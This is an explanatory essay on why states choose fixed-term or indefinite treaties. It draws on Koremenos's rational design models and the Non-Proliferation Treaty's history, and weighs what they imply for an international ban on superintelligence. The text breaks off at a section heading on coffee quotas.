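# Why states choose fixed-term or open-ended treaties, and what this implies for a ban on superintelligence

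## What a treaty's term is and how researchers explain it

A treaty's term is how long it binds the states that join it. Some treaties lapse after a fixed number of years unless the parties continue them, while others have no end date. International relations scholars' main explanation for the choice is that states tend to choose fixed terms when they do not know how the gains from an agreement will be divided among them.

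The reasons states choose fixed-term or open-ended treaties bear on proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Governments that might accept a ten-year halt may not accept one with no end date. They do not know which of them would gain from restraint, and the research examines this kind of uncertainty. Because an end date alone does not determine how easy a treaty is to leave, the legal terms need to be defined first.

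### The clauses that set a treaty's term

Two invented countries, Norland and Maravia, share a strait where cod breed, and their trawlers have nearly emptied it. The two governments agree to stop trawling there, so that more adult fish will reach the coastal waters where each country may still fish. A few clauses, usually at the back of the treaty, determine how long the ban lasts and how either side can leave it. In *Duration and termination*, the treaty lawyer Aust warned negotiators not to leave these clauses to the end of the talks, because they can raise sensitive policy questions.

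| Clause | What Norland and Maravia might agree | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finite duration | The ban lasts ten years | It ends in year ten unless the governments act to continue it |
| Renewal | The governments may extend the ban by five years at a time | The same ban runs for a further term |
| Indefinite duration | The ban has no end date | It continues until some later act ends it |
| Review conference | The governments meet every five years to examine how the ban is working | The ban stays in force unless they agree to change it |
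| Amendment | The governments may jointly alter any article | Particular provisions change and the rest stand |
| Withdrawal clause | Either state may leave on twelve months' notice | With only two parties, one departure ends the treaty |
| Escape clause | Either state may reopen the strait for one season if its fishing towns face ruin | That state suspends the ban for a time and remains a party |

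If governments do nothing, a finite ban with a ten-year term expires after ten years, while an indefinite ban remains law. A state that dislikes how a finite treaty has turned out can therefore wait for it to expire, and a partner that likes it must bargain to keep it. Researchers call this second round of bargaining renegotiation.

Treaties can mix these clauses. The United Nations' handbook for drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), includes the Food Aid Convention of 1999 as an example. The convention was due to lapse in June 2002, but its members extended it twice, by one year and then by two. The legal scholar Helfer noted in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that many two-party agreements combine an initial term with a right to end the treaty on notice.

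The same mixing occurs in treaties without an end date. Article 20 of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines gives the convention "unlimited duration" but also recognises every party's right to withdraw. A withdrawing state must explain its reasons in full and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends. "Indefinite" therefore means only that a treaty has no end date. If Norland and Maravia agree to a ten-year ban with no withdrawal clause, Maravia is committed for ten years, whereas an indefinite ban with twelve months' notice would commit it for only one year.

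Withdrawal clauses vary. Helfer found that some allow withdrawal at any time, while others forbid it for an initial period of years. Some allow it only at fixed intervals or on a particular occasion, and a few treat a state as having withdrawn once it ratifies a later agreement. Most do not require a state to give reasons, although arms control treaties often do.

### What the law supplies when the text is silent

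Negotiators sometimes leave these clauses out. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make and end treaties, then supplies default rules. Article 54 allows a treaty to end, or a party to leave it, either as the text provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Norland and Maravia can therefore end even a supposedly perpetual ban whenever they both agree to.

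Article 56 covers the harder case, in which one state wants to leave a treaty that has no clause on termination or withdrawal. The presumption is that the state may not leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case, it must give at least twelve months' notice. The UN's *Treaty Handbook* places the burden of proof on the state that wants to leave.

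Helfer traced the article to a compromise in the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the convention. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed that a treaty with no provision for ending or leaving it should last indefinitely and end only by mutual agreement, with exceptions for classes such as alliances and commercial treaties. Sir Humphrey Waldock later preferred to sort treaties by type. Under his proposal, states could leave trade agreements, alliances and technical co-operation agreements, while boundary settlements, peace treaties and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The commission was divided over this approach, and the final wording names no types. Although Waldock's list never became law, a ban on superintelligence would be closer to a disarmament treaty than to a trade agreement, and a state trying to leave a ban with no exit clause would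 probably have a weak case.

North Korea tested the presumption in 1997, when it announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could withdraw, because the drafters had left the clause out on purpose and the rights belonged to the people living in the country. The Secretary-General said that North Korea needed the agreement of every other party. North Korea seems to have given way, since it filed an overdue report under the covenant in 2000. A government can always stop complying with a treaty, and the law determines only whether it is then in breach.

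Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances and sets strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state also cannot invoke a change caused by its own breach. Suppose that the cod move to Norland's coast and Maravia gets nothing from the ban. If both governments knew when they signed that the fish might move toward either coast, Maravia would struggle to show that the change was unforeseen. The doctrine gives little help with risks the parties could foresee, so a state worried about such a risk has to secure protection in the treaty's text.

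### The rational design programme

Treaties continue indefinitely by legal default, so the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, treats a finite term as a deliberate departure. She also finds it puzzling that finite terms are common, because the conventional wisdom in her field is that states make their promises credible by binding themselves, and a finite term often binds them for only a few years.

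Koremenos's approach grew out of *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), an article she wrote with Lipson and Snidal. They assumed that states design institutions to advance their own goals, so differences in design are not random. This placed them between realists, who see institutions as little more than reflections of state power, and constructivists, who stress institutions' independent role in spreading norms. They argued that states would not fight so hard over the details of institutions if the details made no difference.

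They identified five ways in which institutions vary: membership (who may join), scope (which issues it covers), centralisation (whether a single body gathers information, settles disputes or enforces rules), control (how members make decisions, including who has a veto) and flexibility (how the arrangement adjusts to new circumstances). Duration is part of flexibility, which they divided into two kinds. Adaptive flexibility lets states deal with a special problem without changing the overall bargain, as when an escape clause in a trade agreement lets a state respond to a sudden surge in steel imports. Transformative flexibility lets states change the bargain itself, through renegotiation clauses or sunset provisions that make the treaty lapse unless states negotiate and ratify it again.

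To explain the variation, the researchers looked at the problems states face. These include the temptation to cheat, disagreement over how to share the benefits, the number of states involved, inequalities among them, and three kinds of uncertainty.

- Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing what consequences an action or an agreement will have. Several governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and none of them knows how much oil lies there or what it will be worth.
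- Uncertainty about behaviour means not knowing what others are doing. A state that has given up biological weapons may be unable to tell whether its partners have done so too.
- Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what others want. Pakistan could read India's nuclear tests as self-defence or as a bid for dominance.

The distinction matters because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different remedy. Koremenos and colleagues argued that flexibility helps states cope with uncertainty about the world but does not reveal whether a partner is cheating. If Norland suspects Maravia of trawling at night, it needs patrol boats or an inspector to find out, because an expiry date will not help it check.

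### Distribution of gains and risk aversion

Suppose the ban in the cod treaty is worth 20 million a year to the two countries together, compared with having no treaty. The distribution of gains is how they divide that 20 million. Nobody knows where the adult fish will settle. If they settle off Norland, Norland gains 50 million a year and Maravia, whose fleet has sat idle without benefit, loses 30 million. If they settle off Maravia, the figures are reversed. If both outcomes are equally likely, each state's expected gain is half of 50 million minus half of 30 million, or 10 million a year.

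A government that cared only about the average would sign. Koremenos and colleagues assumed instead that states are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. Such a state would rather have a sure 10 million than this gamble, and if its aversion is strong enough, it will refuse the gamble altogether. If each million lost weighs as much as two million gained, the treaty is worth half of 50 minus half of 60, or −5 a year, and both governments reject an agreement that would have left them better off on average.

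Now let the ban expire after five years, by which time everyone can see where the fish have gone. The loser will not renew on the old terms. The winner gets nothing if the treaty lapses, so it has a reason to share. If they settle on 10 million each, a twenty-year span looks like this to each of them at the moment of signing, leaving aside any discount for later years:

- rigid treaty: 20 × (−5) = −100
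- five-year term, then an even split: 5 × (−5) + 15 × 10 = 125

With an expiry date, the state accepts a treaty it would otherwise have refused. This calculation favors fixed terms because it leaves out the expense and effort of renegotiating and the possibility that the winner will hold out for more.

Uncertainty about who will gain is different from a dispute over known gains. If both governments had known from the start that the fish would go to Norland, they would have disagreed only over how much Norland should pay. Koremenos and colleagues used the term "distribution problem" only for disagreements over which known outcome to choose. Their example was the Pacific salmon fishery, where Canada and the United States know the size of the total catch and argue over each country's share. Uncertainty about who will gain and distribution problems often occur together.

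### The conjectures on flexibility

The article contains sixteen conjectures linking problems to design features. Three concern flexibility:

- F1, on ignorance of consequences: "Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world."
- F2, on disagreement over shares: "Flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem."
- F3, on how many states are involved: "Flexibility decreases with number."

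F1 follows the same reasoning as the cod example, with one qualification. When uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low, risk-averse states will avoid a rigid commitment altogether. They choose flexibility when the benefits are large enough that they do not want to forgo them. F2 is based on the idea that states bargain harder over terms they must live with for longer, so a more flexible agreement lowers the stakes of each round of negotiation.

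F3, by contrast, predicts less flexibility as the number of parties grows. Renegotiation takes time and money, and it lets each party hold up the agreement to seek a larger share. Both problems get worse as more states join. Koremenos and colleagues observed that commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. They acknowledged that the number of parties may matter little for withdrawal clauses, since a state can use one without convening the others.

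These are conjectures that the three scholars did not formally derive in the article, and each conjecture describes the effect of one factor with everything else held constant. A superintelligence ban would combine deep uncertainty about the world, which favours flexibility under F1, with a large number of parties, which counts against flexibility under F3. The article has no formula for weighing one against the other.

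F1 also doesn't predict when states will choose an end date in particular, because the article's "flexibility" includes sunset provisions, escape clauses and easier amendment, and overlaps with withdrawal rights. The article illustrates learning from experience with the Antarctic Treaty, which has no expiry date. For the first thirty years, the parties could change it only by unanimous consent; after that, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule. An open-ended treaty is therefore compatible with F1 if it is flexible in some other way. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) offers a narrower theory of when states will prefer an end date, based on uncertainty over the division of gains.

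## A trial term while states learn who gains: the model and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the cod example, five years of the ban showed both governments where the fish had gone. The effects of real treaties are seldom so clear. Catches also rise and fall with sea temperature and disease, so a good season off Norland's coast may have nothing to do with the ban. Koremenos built her 2001 model around this difficulty. In the model, states sign an agreement without knowing how it will divide the gains, and they find out only by living under it and separating its effects from those of other events. She compared an agreement to what economists call an experience good, which a buyer can judge only by using it.

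### How the model works

Two states are considering an agreement. Without one, each receives an outcome every period, which could be its national income or some measure of its military security. The outcome consists of a base level that the state expects and a random shock that pushes the result above or below it. These shocks are the noise. An agreement adds a total gain, g, whose size both states know in advance. They bargain over the shares they expect, m for the first state and g − m for the second, but the actual division departs from the expected one by an amount, e, that neither knows when it signs. With the base levels set to zero, the outcomes in each period are:

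- first state: m + e + u₁
- second state: g − (m + e) + u₂

The variable e takes a random value at the start of the agreement and keeps it throughout, while the noise terms, u₁ and u₂, take new values every period. The states could learn e exactly from a single period if there were no noise, but with noise they need several periods to tell a lasting effect of the agreement from a run of good or bad luck.

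Koremenos gives the example of a joint research venture that will earn two states $25 billion, with each expecting half. The first state had forecast a national income of $1 trillion, but its actual income is $1.05 trillion. Some of the extra $50 billion may come from the venture and some from a good harvest, and one year's accounts can't show how much came from each.

Both states start with the same beliefs about how likely each value of e is, and they revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Neither has private information, so neither can bluff about how well it has done when they bargain again. They also know the odds of each value but not which one will occur. The economist Frank Knight called this risk and kept "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody knows the odds. Simmons and Steinberg (2007), in *International Law and International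 Relations*, reprinted Koremenos's article alongside a critique by the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who objected that rational design scholars in effect reduce uncertainty to risk. His objection probably matters most for new technologies, where governments may not even agree on the list of possible outcomes.

Koremenos explained her other assumptions by asking what states would do without them:

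- If states cared nothing for the future, they would not sign agreements at all.
- If they were indifferent to risk, they would always choose an indefinite duration and save the cost of renegotiating.
- If they could cheaply write a contract that fixed a division for every possible outcome, they would have nothing left to renegotiate.
- If renegotiating were free, they would do it whenever they learned something new.
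- If breaking an agreement were free, they would sign for an indefinite duration and walk out when the division disappointed them.

### One long agreement or a trial term

The basic version of the model has two states and two periods. The states first bargain over the expected split of the gains. Each then chooses between no agreement, one agreement that covers both periods, and a one-period agreement with renegotiation before the second period. They reach an agreement only if both choose the same kind. At the end of the first period, each state sees both states' outcomes. Under the one-period agreement, they then bargain again, and if the talks fail they go back to having no agreement. Under the two-period agreement, either state may break the agreement, pay a penalty and seek a new one.

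When they renegotiate, the states change the terms so that each again expects the gain it expected at the outset. If the research venture has favoured the first state's industry, that state puts up more of the money under the new agreement. A trial term therefore works like insurance, because neither state knows at signing whether renegotiation will help or hurt it, and both value the narrower range of outcomes.

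A trial term protects the unlucky state only to the extent that the lucky one is willing to accept a more even division afterward. Koremenos assumed that the two states' relative bargaining power stays constant. She acknowledged that a state that has done well might bargain harder the second time, in which case the new deal would undo only part of the first period's luck and fewer states would choose to renegotiate. However, a trial term becomes more attractive if states care about doing better than their partner, as realists believe, because a lopsided division then hurts the loser more.

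Two hypotheses follow, both for risk-averse states and with everything else held equal:

- Greater uncertainty about the division, meaning a larger variance of e, makes states more likely to choose a trial term followed by renegotiation.
- Greater noise, meaning a larger variance of u, makes them more likely to choose one long agreement.

Uncertainty favours a trial term because states have more to insure against and because a large e stands out more clearly from the noise, so they learn more in the first period. Noise counts against a trial term because states can't correct a division of gains they can't see, yet still have to pay for the talks. Greater uncertainty also makes every kind of agreement less attractive to a risk-averse state. A trial term reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because states are uninsured in the first period and never learn e perfectly.

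Koremenos illustrated both hypotheses with simulated choices. She set the base outcome at 20 and the gain at 8, divided equally on average, and let each shock take the value −2, 0 or 2. With the noise fixed, she raised the probability of each non-zero value of e from 0.3 to 0.5. The long agreement was better at first, but the trial term became better as the probability rose. When she fixed the distribution of e and raised the noise, the states switched from the trial term to the long agreement. In these simulations, reaching an agreement mattered far more than choosing the right term for it, because the two kinds of agreement never differed by more than about 0.04 in expected utility, while having no agreement lowered each state's expected utility by at least 0.2.

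A more general version of the model has no final period. States choose between no agreement, one indefinite agreement, and a finite agreement followed by an indefinite one. If they choose a finite agreement, they also choose its length. More noise lowers the value of a trial, but it also lengthens any trial that states still think is worth having, because they need more time to learn.

### A simplified illustration

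The trade-off fits into one line of arithmetic. The formula below is a simplified illustration and does not appear in Koremenos's article.

Suppose that one state's gain from the uncertain part of the division is the other's loss, and that this part has variance V. The noise in what the states observe has variance N. After one period they see a surprise, part treaty and part luck. Their best estimate attributes a share V/(V + N) of it to the treaty. With V = 4 and N = 1, they put four-fifths of any surprise down to the treaty, and with N = 12 only a quarter. Renegotiation cancels the part they have identified, which removes V²/(V + N) from the variance each state faces in the second period. By a standard approximation, a state with risk aversion r values each unit of variance removed at r/2. The benefit arrives one period late, so the discount factor d reduces it. If k is the present cost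 to each state of renegotiating, a trial term pays when

d × (r/2) × V²/(V + N) > k

The table uses r = 1, d = 0.9 and k = 1.

| Uncertainty V | Noise N | Variance removed | Value of renegotiating | Does a trial term pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.44 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.45 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.60 | No |

The first two rows differ only in noise, and the extra noise in the second is enough to make the trial not worthwhile. In the third row the noise is low, but the states have too little at stake to justify a second negotiation. Attitudes to risk also matter. With r = 3, the noisy case in the second row is worth 1.35, and the trial becomes worthwhile.

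The two-period model understates the value of learning if the second agreement will last forever. Suppose the states can wait T periods before renegotiating. Averaging over T periods cuts the noise to N/T, but waiting delays the benefit, which becomes d^T/(1 − d) × (r/2) × V²/(V + N/T). With V = 4 and N = 1, the benefit is highest after one or two periods, which are equally good. With N = 12, it is highest after four periods, at about 7.5. That is well above the cost of 1, so a longer trial is worthwhile even though this much noise ruled out a trial in the two-period case.

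### When learning ends an agreement

States in Koremenos's model use what they learn to repair the bargain. If they have no way to repair it, learning can lead them to abandon it. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2023) studied agreements that favour one party, when nobody knows which one and either may leave at any time. They found that such agreements "can last too long, or end too quickly". They used the theory of strategic experimentation, which treats an uncertain option as a slot machine whose odds a player can learn only by playing. In their model, the machine runs only while both parties play, so when one leaves, the other stops learning too.

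A revised version by Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) includes a simple case that shows the mechanism. Each state receives a steady payoff if it stays outside the agreement. If both join, the favoured state receives occasional rewards, such as a favourable ruling in a trade dispute, and the other receives nothing. Both states learn which of them the agreement favours when the first reward arrives, and the other state then leaves.

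Suppose each state gets 1 per period outside the agreement, while inside it the favoured state gets 4 on average and the other gets nothing. Together the states get 4 inside the agreement and 2 outside. A state will join only if it thinks it has at least a 25 per cent chance of being favoured. If both believe that the first state has an 80 per cent chance, the second expects only 0.8 and refuses to join, so no agreement forms. If the chances are even, both join, but the agreement collapses at the first ruling even though it is still worth twice as much as the alternative. The loser has no reason to stay, and the winner cannot offer it one because the model does not include renegotiation.

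In this setting, an agreement can last longer when the parties don't know who gains from it. In the 2023 version, vaguer terms slowed learning and prolonged the agreement, while precedent could shorten it by making future rulings too predictable. In the 2025 version, outsiders also benefit while the agreement is in force. If they benefit enough, the best arrangement produces rulings as slowly as it can while still persuading both parties to sign. Bowen and colleagues' leading example is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization. The United States learned over time that the body's rulings went against its use of protective tariffs, and disabled the body in 2019.

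The two models differ mainly in what happens after states learn who gains. A trial term is valuable if the winner can then compensate the loser, but dangerous if it can't. In both models the division of gains settles once, so neither fits states whose gains keep shifting. Under a ban on superintelligence, governments might learn little about who would have gained from building it, which would weaken either mechanism.

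### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 25-year term

Koremenos applied her model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which was signed in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty offers them access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate towards disarmament.

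The two superpowers wanted the treaty to run indefinitely. Graham reports in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that the American draft of August 1965 was to stay in force "indefinitely" and the Soviet draft of the following month was to have "unlimited" duration. Both drafts let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Having no end date was normal for the time, as in the test ban treaty of 1963 and the Latin American nuclear-free-zone treaty of 1967. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco cites a State Department paper from February 1967 which shows that American officials expected some resistance and thought a review conference would be enough to overcome it.

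Resistance to an unlimited term came largely from America's allies. Italy's representative, Roberto Caracciolo, said it was "not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". In October 1967 he proposed a fixed term, of unspecified length, that would renew automatically for every state that had not given six months' notice of leaving. West German officials feared the treaty would hold back their country's industry, and the government wanted a term of five to ten years. The Swiss government wrote that nuclear science was developing too quickly and unpredictably for anyone to sign an unlimited commitment. It suggested a definite period, followed by a conference to decide on renewal.

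These objections fit the first hypothesis fairly well. Koremenos sorted the unknowns into security, economic and political ones, and most of them concerned who would gain. Nobody knew which states would join, and a state would gain much less from the treaty if its main rival stayed out. Japan's nuclear industry worried that inspections might force it to shut down plants. Italy feared that a permanent division between France and Britain, which had the bomb, and Germany and Italy, which did not, would make European unification impossible. Some allies that relied on American protection opposed a treaty that might outlast their alliance. They did not propose tying the treaty's duration to America's membership of NATO, which Koremenos took as a sign that states find it hard to write contracts for every contingency.

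The model can also explain the split between the superpowers and other states. A nuclear-weapon state could at worst discover that its weapons were useless, while a state without them might discover that it had given up the bomb while its enemies had it. The states without nuclear weapons had more to lose, so they wanted a way to reconsider.

One of the Swiss government's arguments was instead about how other states would behave. The government said that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their armaments. A trial term addresses this worry by letting those states refuse to extend the treaty later. Koremenos noted that a broader model could treat the nuclear powers' effort to disarm as something the other parties cannot observe directly, and those parties' willingness to extend the treaty as the reward for that effort.

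Supporters of unlimited duration made an argument that the learning model does not include. They argued that a known end date would put pressure on states to have weapons ready by then, and that these preparations would undermine the treaty while it was still in force. They also wanted the treaty to last long enough for further disarmament agreements to build on it.

The American and Soviet co-chairmen settled the matter in January 1968. Under Article X, a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force, and a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The Soviet Union had refused to let states leave easily at the end of the first term, so the co-chairmen dropped the automatic exit that Italy had proposed. Onderco cites Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat and historian of the treaty, who explained the choice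 of 25 years by the fact that the nuclear age was itself barely 25 years old. The choice therefore probably had little to do with any estimate of how long states would need to learn who gained from the treaty.

It is also doubtful that the treaty would have expired if the parties had done nothing. Graham, general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in 1989 that it would not. On his reading, the conference could choose how long to extend the treaty but could not end it immediately, and if the conference failed to decide, the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. India and Nigeria, however, had both spoken of the treaty "expiring" in 1995. Graham's official position gave him an interest in his reading, but no government had argued during the original negotiations that the treaty would end after 25 years, and Egypt had accepted the clause on condition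 that it could not end the treaty.

The difference affects how well the treaty fits the model. In Koremenos's model, states renegotiate with no agreement to fall back on, and that prospect makes a winner share its gains. If Graham was right, opponents of the NPT couldn't threaten to let it lapse. The parties had set a date for reconsidering the treaty's length, but they had little power to change its terms, because that required an amendment and every nuclear-weapon state party could veto amendments.

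### What states had learned by 1995

Koremenos found much evidence of learning in the intervening years. The parties met every five years to review the treaty article by article. At the 1980 conference they disagreed so sharply about civilian technology and arms control that they issued no final document. By 1985 many of the economic fears had faded. Trade in civilian nuclear materials was flourishing under inspection, and new suppliers such as France and West Germany had emerged. The peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, which the treaty had promised to share, had turned out to be worthless, so no state lost by going without them. European integration went ahead despite the distinction between states with and without the bomb.

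Interviews with participants suggest that essentially all the parties that met in New York in April 1995 favoured some extension, but they disagreed about whether it should be indefinite or for successive 25-year periods. Koremenos regarded this broad support as powerful evidence of learning. The treaty's sequence of a finite term, a review and then an indefinite commitment also matches the infinite-horizon version of her model.

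The evidence is weaker than the match suggests. Koremenos judged the noise around the NPT to be high, since a year of slow growth could have many causes besides a decision to forgo a nuclear industry. High noise can lead to a long trial or no trial, so the 25-year term fits the model, but an indefinite treaty would have fit it too. She acknowledged that a single case cannot test the first hypothesis and offered the NPT as a sign that the model is plausible. She also took the deadlock of 1980 as a sign that states still did not know how the treaty divided its gains. But states can disagree about a division they understand, as they seem to have done on disarmament. By the 1990s the non-nuclear states could see what the nuclear powers had done about Article VI, and many thought it was too little.

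### Pressure, guarantees and side bargains

America's European allies had resisted an unlimited treaty in 1967, but by 1995 they supported an indefinite extension. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up mainly of developing countries, whose complaint was about disarmament.

Learning accounts for part of the allies' change of mind, but Onderco gives other reasons too. The United States addressed its allies' security concerns with conventional military assistance and credible guarantees, including a share in NATO's nuclear arrangements. Attitudes also changed, and nuclear weapons came to seem undesirable, especially in Germany. In the model's terms, the allies learned that the treaty suited them, but the United States had also changed what they got from it by acting outside the treaty, years before the conference.

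Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, attributed the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 to American power. They argued that a government that disliked the treaty could play the superpowers off against each other during the Cold War, but not after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States and several allies, in their view, used "diplomatic arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics" to outmanoeuvre a large majority of the world's states. If Washington had simply believed that fewer nuclear states meant a safer world, they reasoned, it could easily have won support by accepting the majority's demand for a firmer commitment to disarm. They explained its refusal by arguing that nuclear weapons in other hands are the main limit on a dominant power, so the United States had a strong motive to stop their spread and none to give up its own.

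This account challenges the learning model's assumption that bargaining power stays constant between the first agreement and the second. The United States wanted an unlimited treaty in 1965 and still wanted one in 1995. In the 1960s it failed to get one, even though the Soviet Union wanted the same thing. It succeeded in 1995, when it had no rival.

Indefinite extension won support through both persuasion and pressure. Canada had gathered at least 90 signatures for it by the third week of the conference, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. That was a majority of the treaty's 179 parties, which was all Article X required. South Africa had earlier explored a 25-year rolling extension, but dropped the idea after failing to win over enough of the Non-Aligned Movement and coming under pressure from the United States and its allies. From then on, opponents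 had little hope of preventing indefinite extension and could only bargain over what they would get in return.

*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the treaty's extension to a stronger review process and a set of principles on disarmament. The conference adopted both. The principles called for finishing negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban by September 1996 and for the "determined pursuit" of cuts in nuclear arsenals. To satisfy the Arab states, the conference also adopted a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which the Acronym Institute described as a watered-down version of a draft by fourteen Arab states. Kimball and Rydell judge that the parties needed this resolution to extend the treaty without a vote. The extension decision itself recorded only that a majority existed for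 indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely.

Learning probably explains why hardly anyone wanted the treaty to end, but not why the parties chose an indefinite extension over another 25 years, because a state satisfied with the treaty's record could have supported either. American power and the promises in the package explain that choice better. Koremenos reports that Canada won over some states without nuclear weapons by saying that an indefinite treaty would hold the nuclear powers permanently to their promise to disarm, but this was a prediction about how states would behave after the extension.

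### The record since 1995

In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 on 22 further actions. But they disagreed on whether the treaty's extension depended on keeping such promises. Many states held that the decision to extend had been conditional on the other parts of the package, while the nuclear-weapon states and their allies preferred to treat each part as independent. The dispute had little practical effect on how long the treaty would last, because the package contained no procedure for undoing the extension if the nuclear powers didn't keep their promises.

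No review conference since 2010 has agreed on a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, the subject of the resolution the Arab states had obtained twenty years earlier. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference also failed, ending on 22 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and protested that an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites had been removed from the text. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document to the delegates and called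 a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Observers disagree about how much a failed conference reveals. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blamed the failure on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and concluded that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Others see a wider problem. Before the 2026 conference opened, Du Preez judged in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that divisions on the treaty's central issues were at least as wide as in 1995. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, published in November 2026, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions in all three areas of the treaty: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) asked in its subtitle how to re-energise a review process that, in the magazine's words, "is becoming irrelevant".

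The delegates in 2026 nevertheless affirmed their general support for the treaty, and it remained in force. If the parties had chosen a 25-year extension in 1995, they would have had to decide the treaty's future again in 2020, between the failed review conferences of 2015 and 2022. The indefinite extension avoided that decision, but it also left the states most dissatisfied with the pace of disarmament without a scheduled vote at which they could make their support conditional on faster progress.

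## Repeated short terms when the gains keep shifting

A trial term works if experience shows who will gain from a treaty. But suppose the cod in the strait keep moving. They gather off Norland for a few years, then warmer water drives them towards Maravia, and later they move again. After five years of the ban, both governments would know where the fish are now, but little about where they will be in fifteen years. If the governments renegotiated once and then signed an indefinite treaty, its terms would soon be out of date.

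### Insurance against later shocks

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) examines this second kind of uncertainty. States negotiate the best agreement they can with the information they have, but events beyond their control later change what it is worth to each of them. A state that expects such shocks may refuse to sign. A finite term insures the state against them, because it is bound by the old terms only until the treaty expires.

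Koremenos derived three predictions from a formal model and tested them on a random sample of treaties:

- States are more likely to choose a finite term when they face more uncertainty.
- They are also more likely to choose one when they are more averse to risk.
- They are less likely to choose one when it costs more.

In her earlier learning model, one renegotiation can deal with most of the problem, and the states can then drop the end date. If shocks keep arriving, each new bargain goes out of date too, so after 25 years the states have almost as much reason to want an end date as when they first signed.

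The trade-off comes from the economics of labour contracts. A union and an employer who fix wages for three years avoid bargaining every year, but if prices jump in the first year, the workers must wait two more years for a rise. Jo Anna Gray argued in *On Indexation and Contract Length* (1978) that such contracts should be longer when bargaining is expensive and shorter when the economy is less predictable. Milton Harris and Bengt Holmstrom also studied how long a contract should last in *On the Duration of Agreements* (1987). Koremenos drew on both papers and applied the reasoning to states.

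*Contracting on Time* (2005) models a buyer and a seller who must decide how much to invest in their relationship. They can reach the efficient level of investment either through a series of fixed-term contracts that they constantly renegotiate or through one perpetual contract that either party can end on notice.

### How often to renegotiate

This simplified illustration is not from Koremenos's article. Two states start with a division of gains that both accept. New shocks push the division either way, so the variance of each state's gain grows by v a year. Renegotiation returns the division to its starting point and lowers each state's payoff by k. Both states can see how far the division has moved, so there is no noise. As in the earlier illustration, r measures aversion to risk, and each unit of variance lowers a state's payoff by r/2.

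The variance is zero just after a negotiation and vT after T years. Its average over the term is therefore vT/2, which costs each state rvT/4 a year. The cost of renegotiating, spread over the term, adds k/T a year. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which happens when

T = 2√(k/(rv))

With r = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Case | Growth in variance, v | Cost of renegotiating, k | Best interval, T | Total cost per year |
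|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, cheap talks | 0.16 | 4 | 10 years | 0.8 |
| Fast change, cheap talks | 1 | 4 | 4 years | 2 |
| Fast change, costly talks | 1 | 100 | 20 years | 10 |

In the third case, talks are more costly, as they might be if many parties had to agree. The states therefore wait 20 years between negotiations, even though the gains shift as fast as in the second case. The last column also shows that a state in the third case shouldn't sign a treaty of any length if it expects to gain less than 10 a year. A ban on superintelligence might well resemble this case, since AI changes quickly and a ban would need many parties.

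The formula yields an indefinite treaty only if v is zero, because it assumes that the gains drift ever further from their starting point. But some shocks cancel out, as good and bad harvests tend to. The variance then stops growing, and if talks are expensive enough, the states do better to sign once and keep the same terms.

### The fight over coffee quotas

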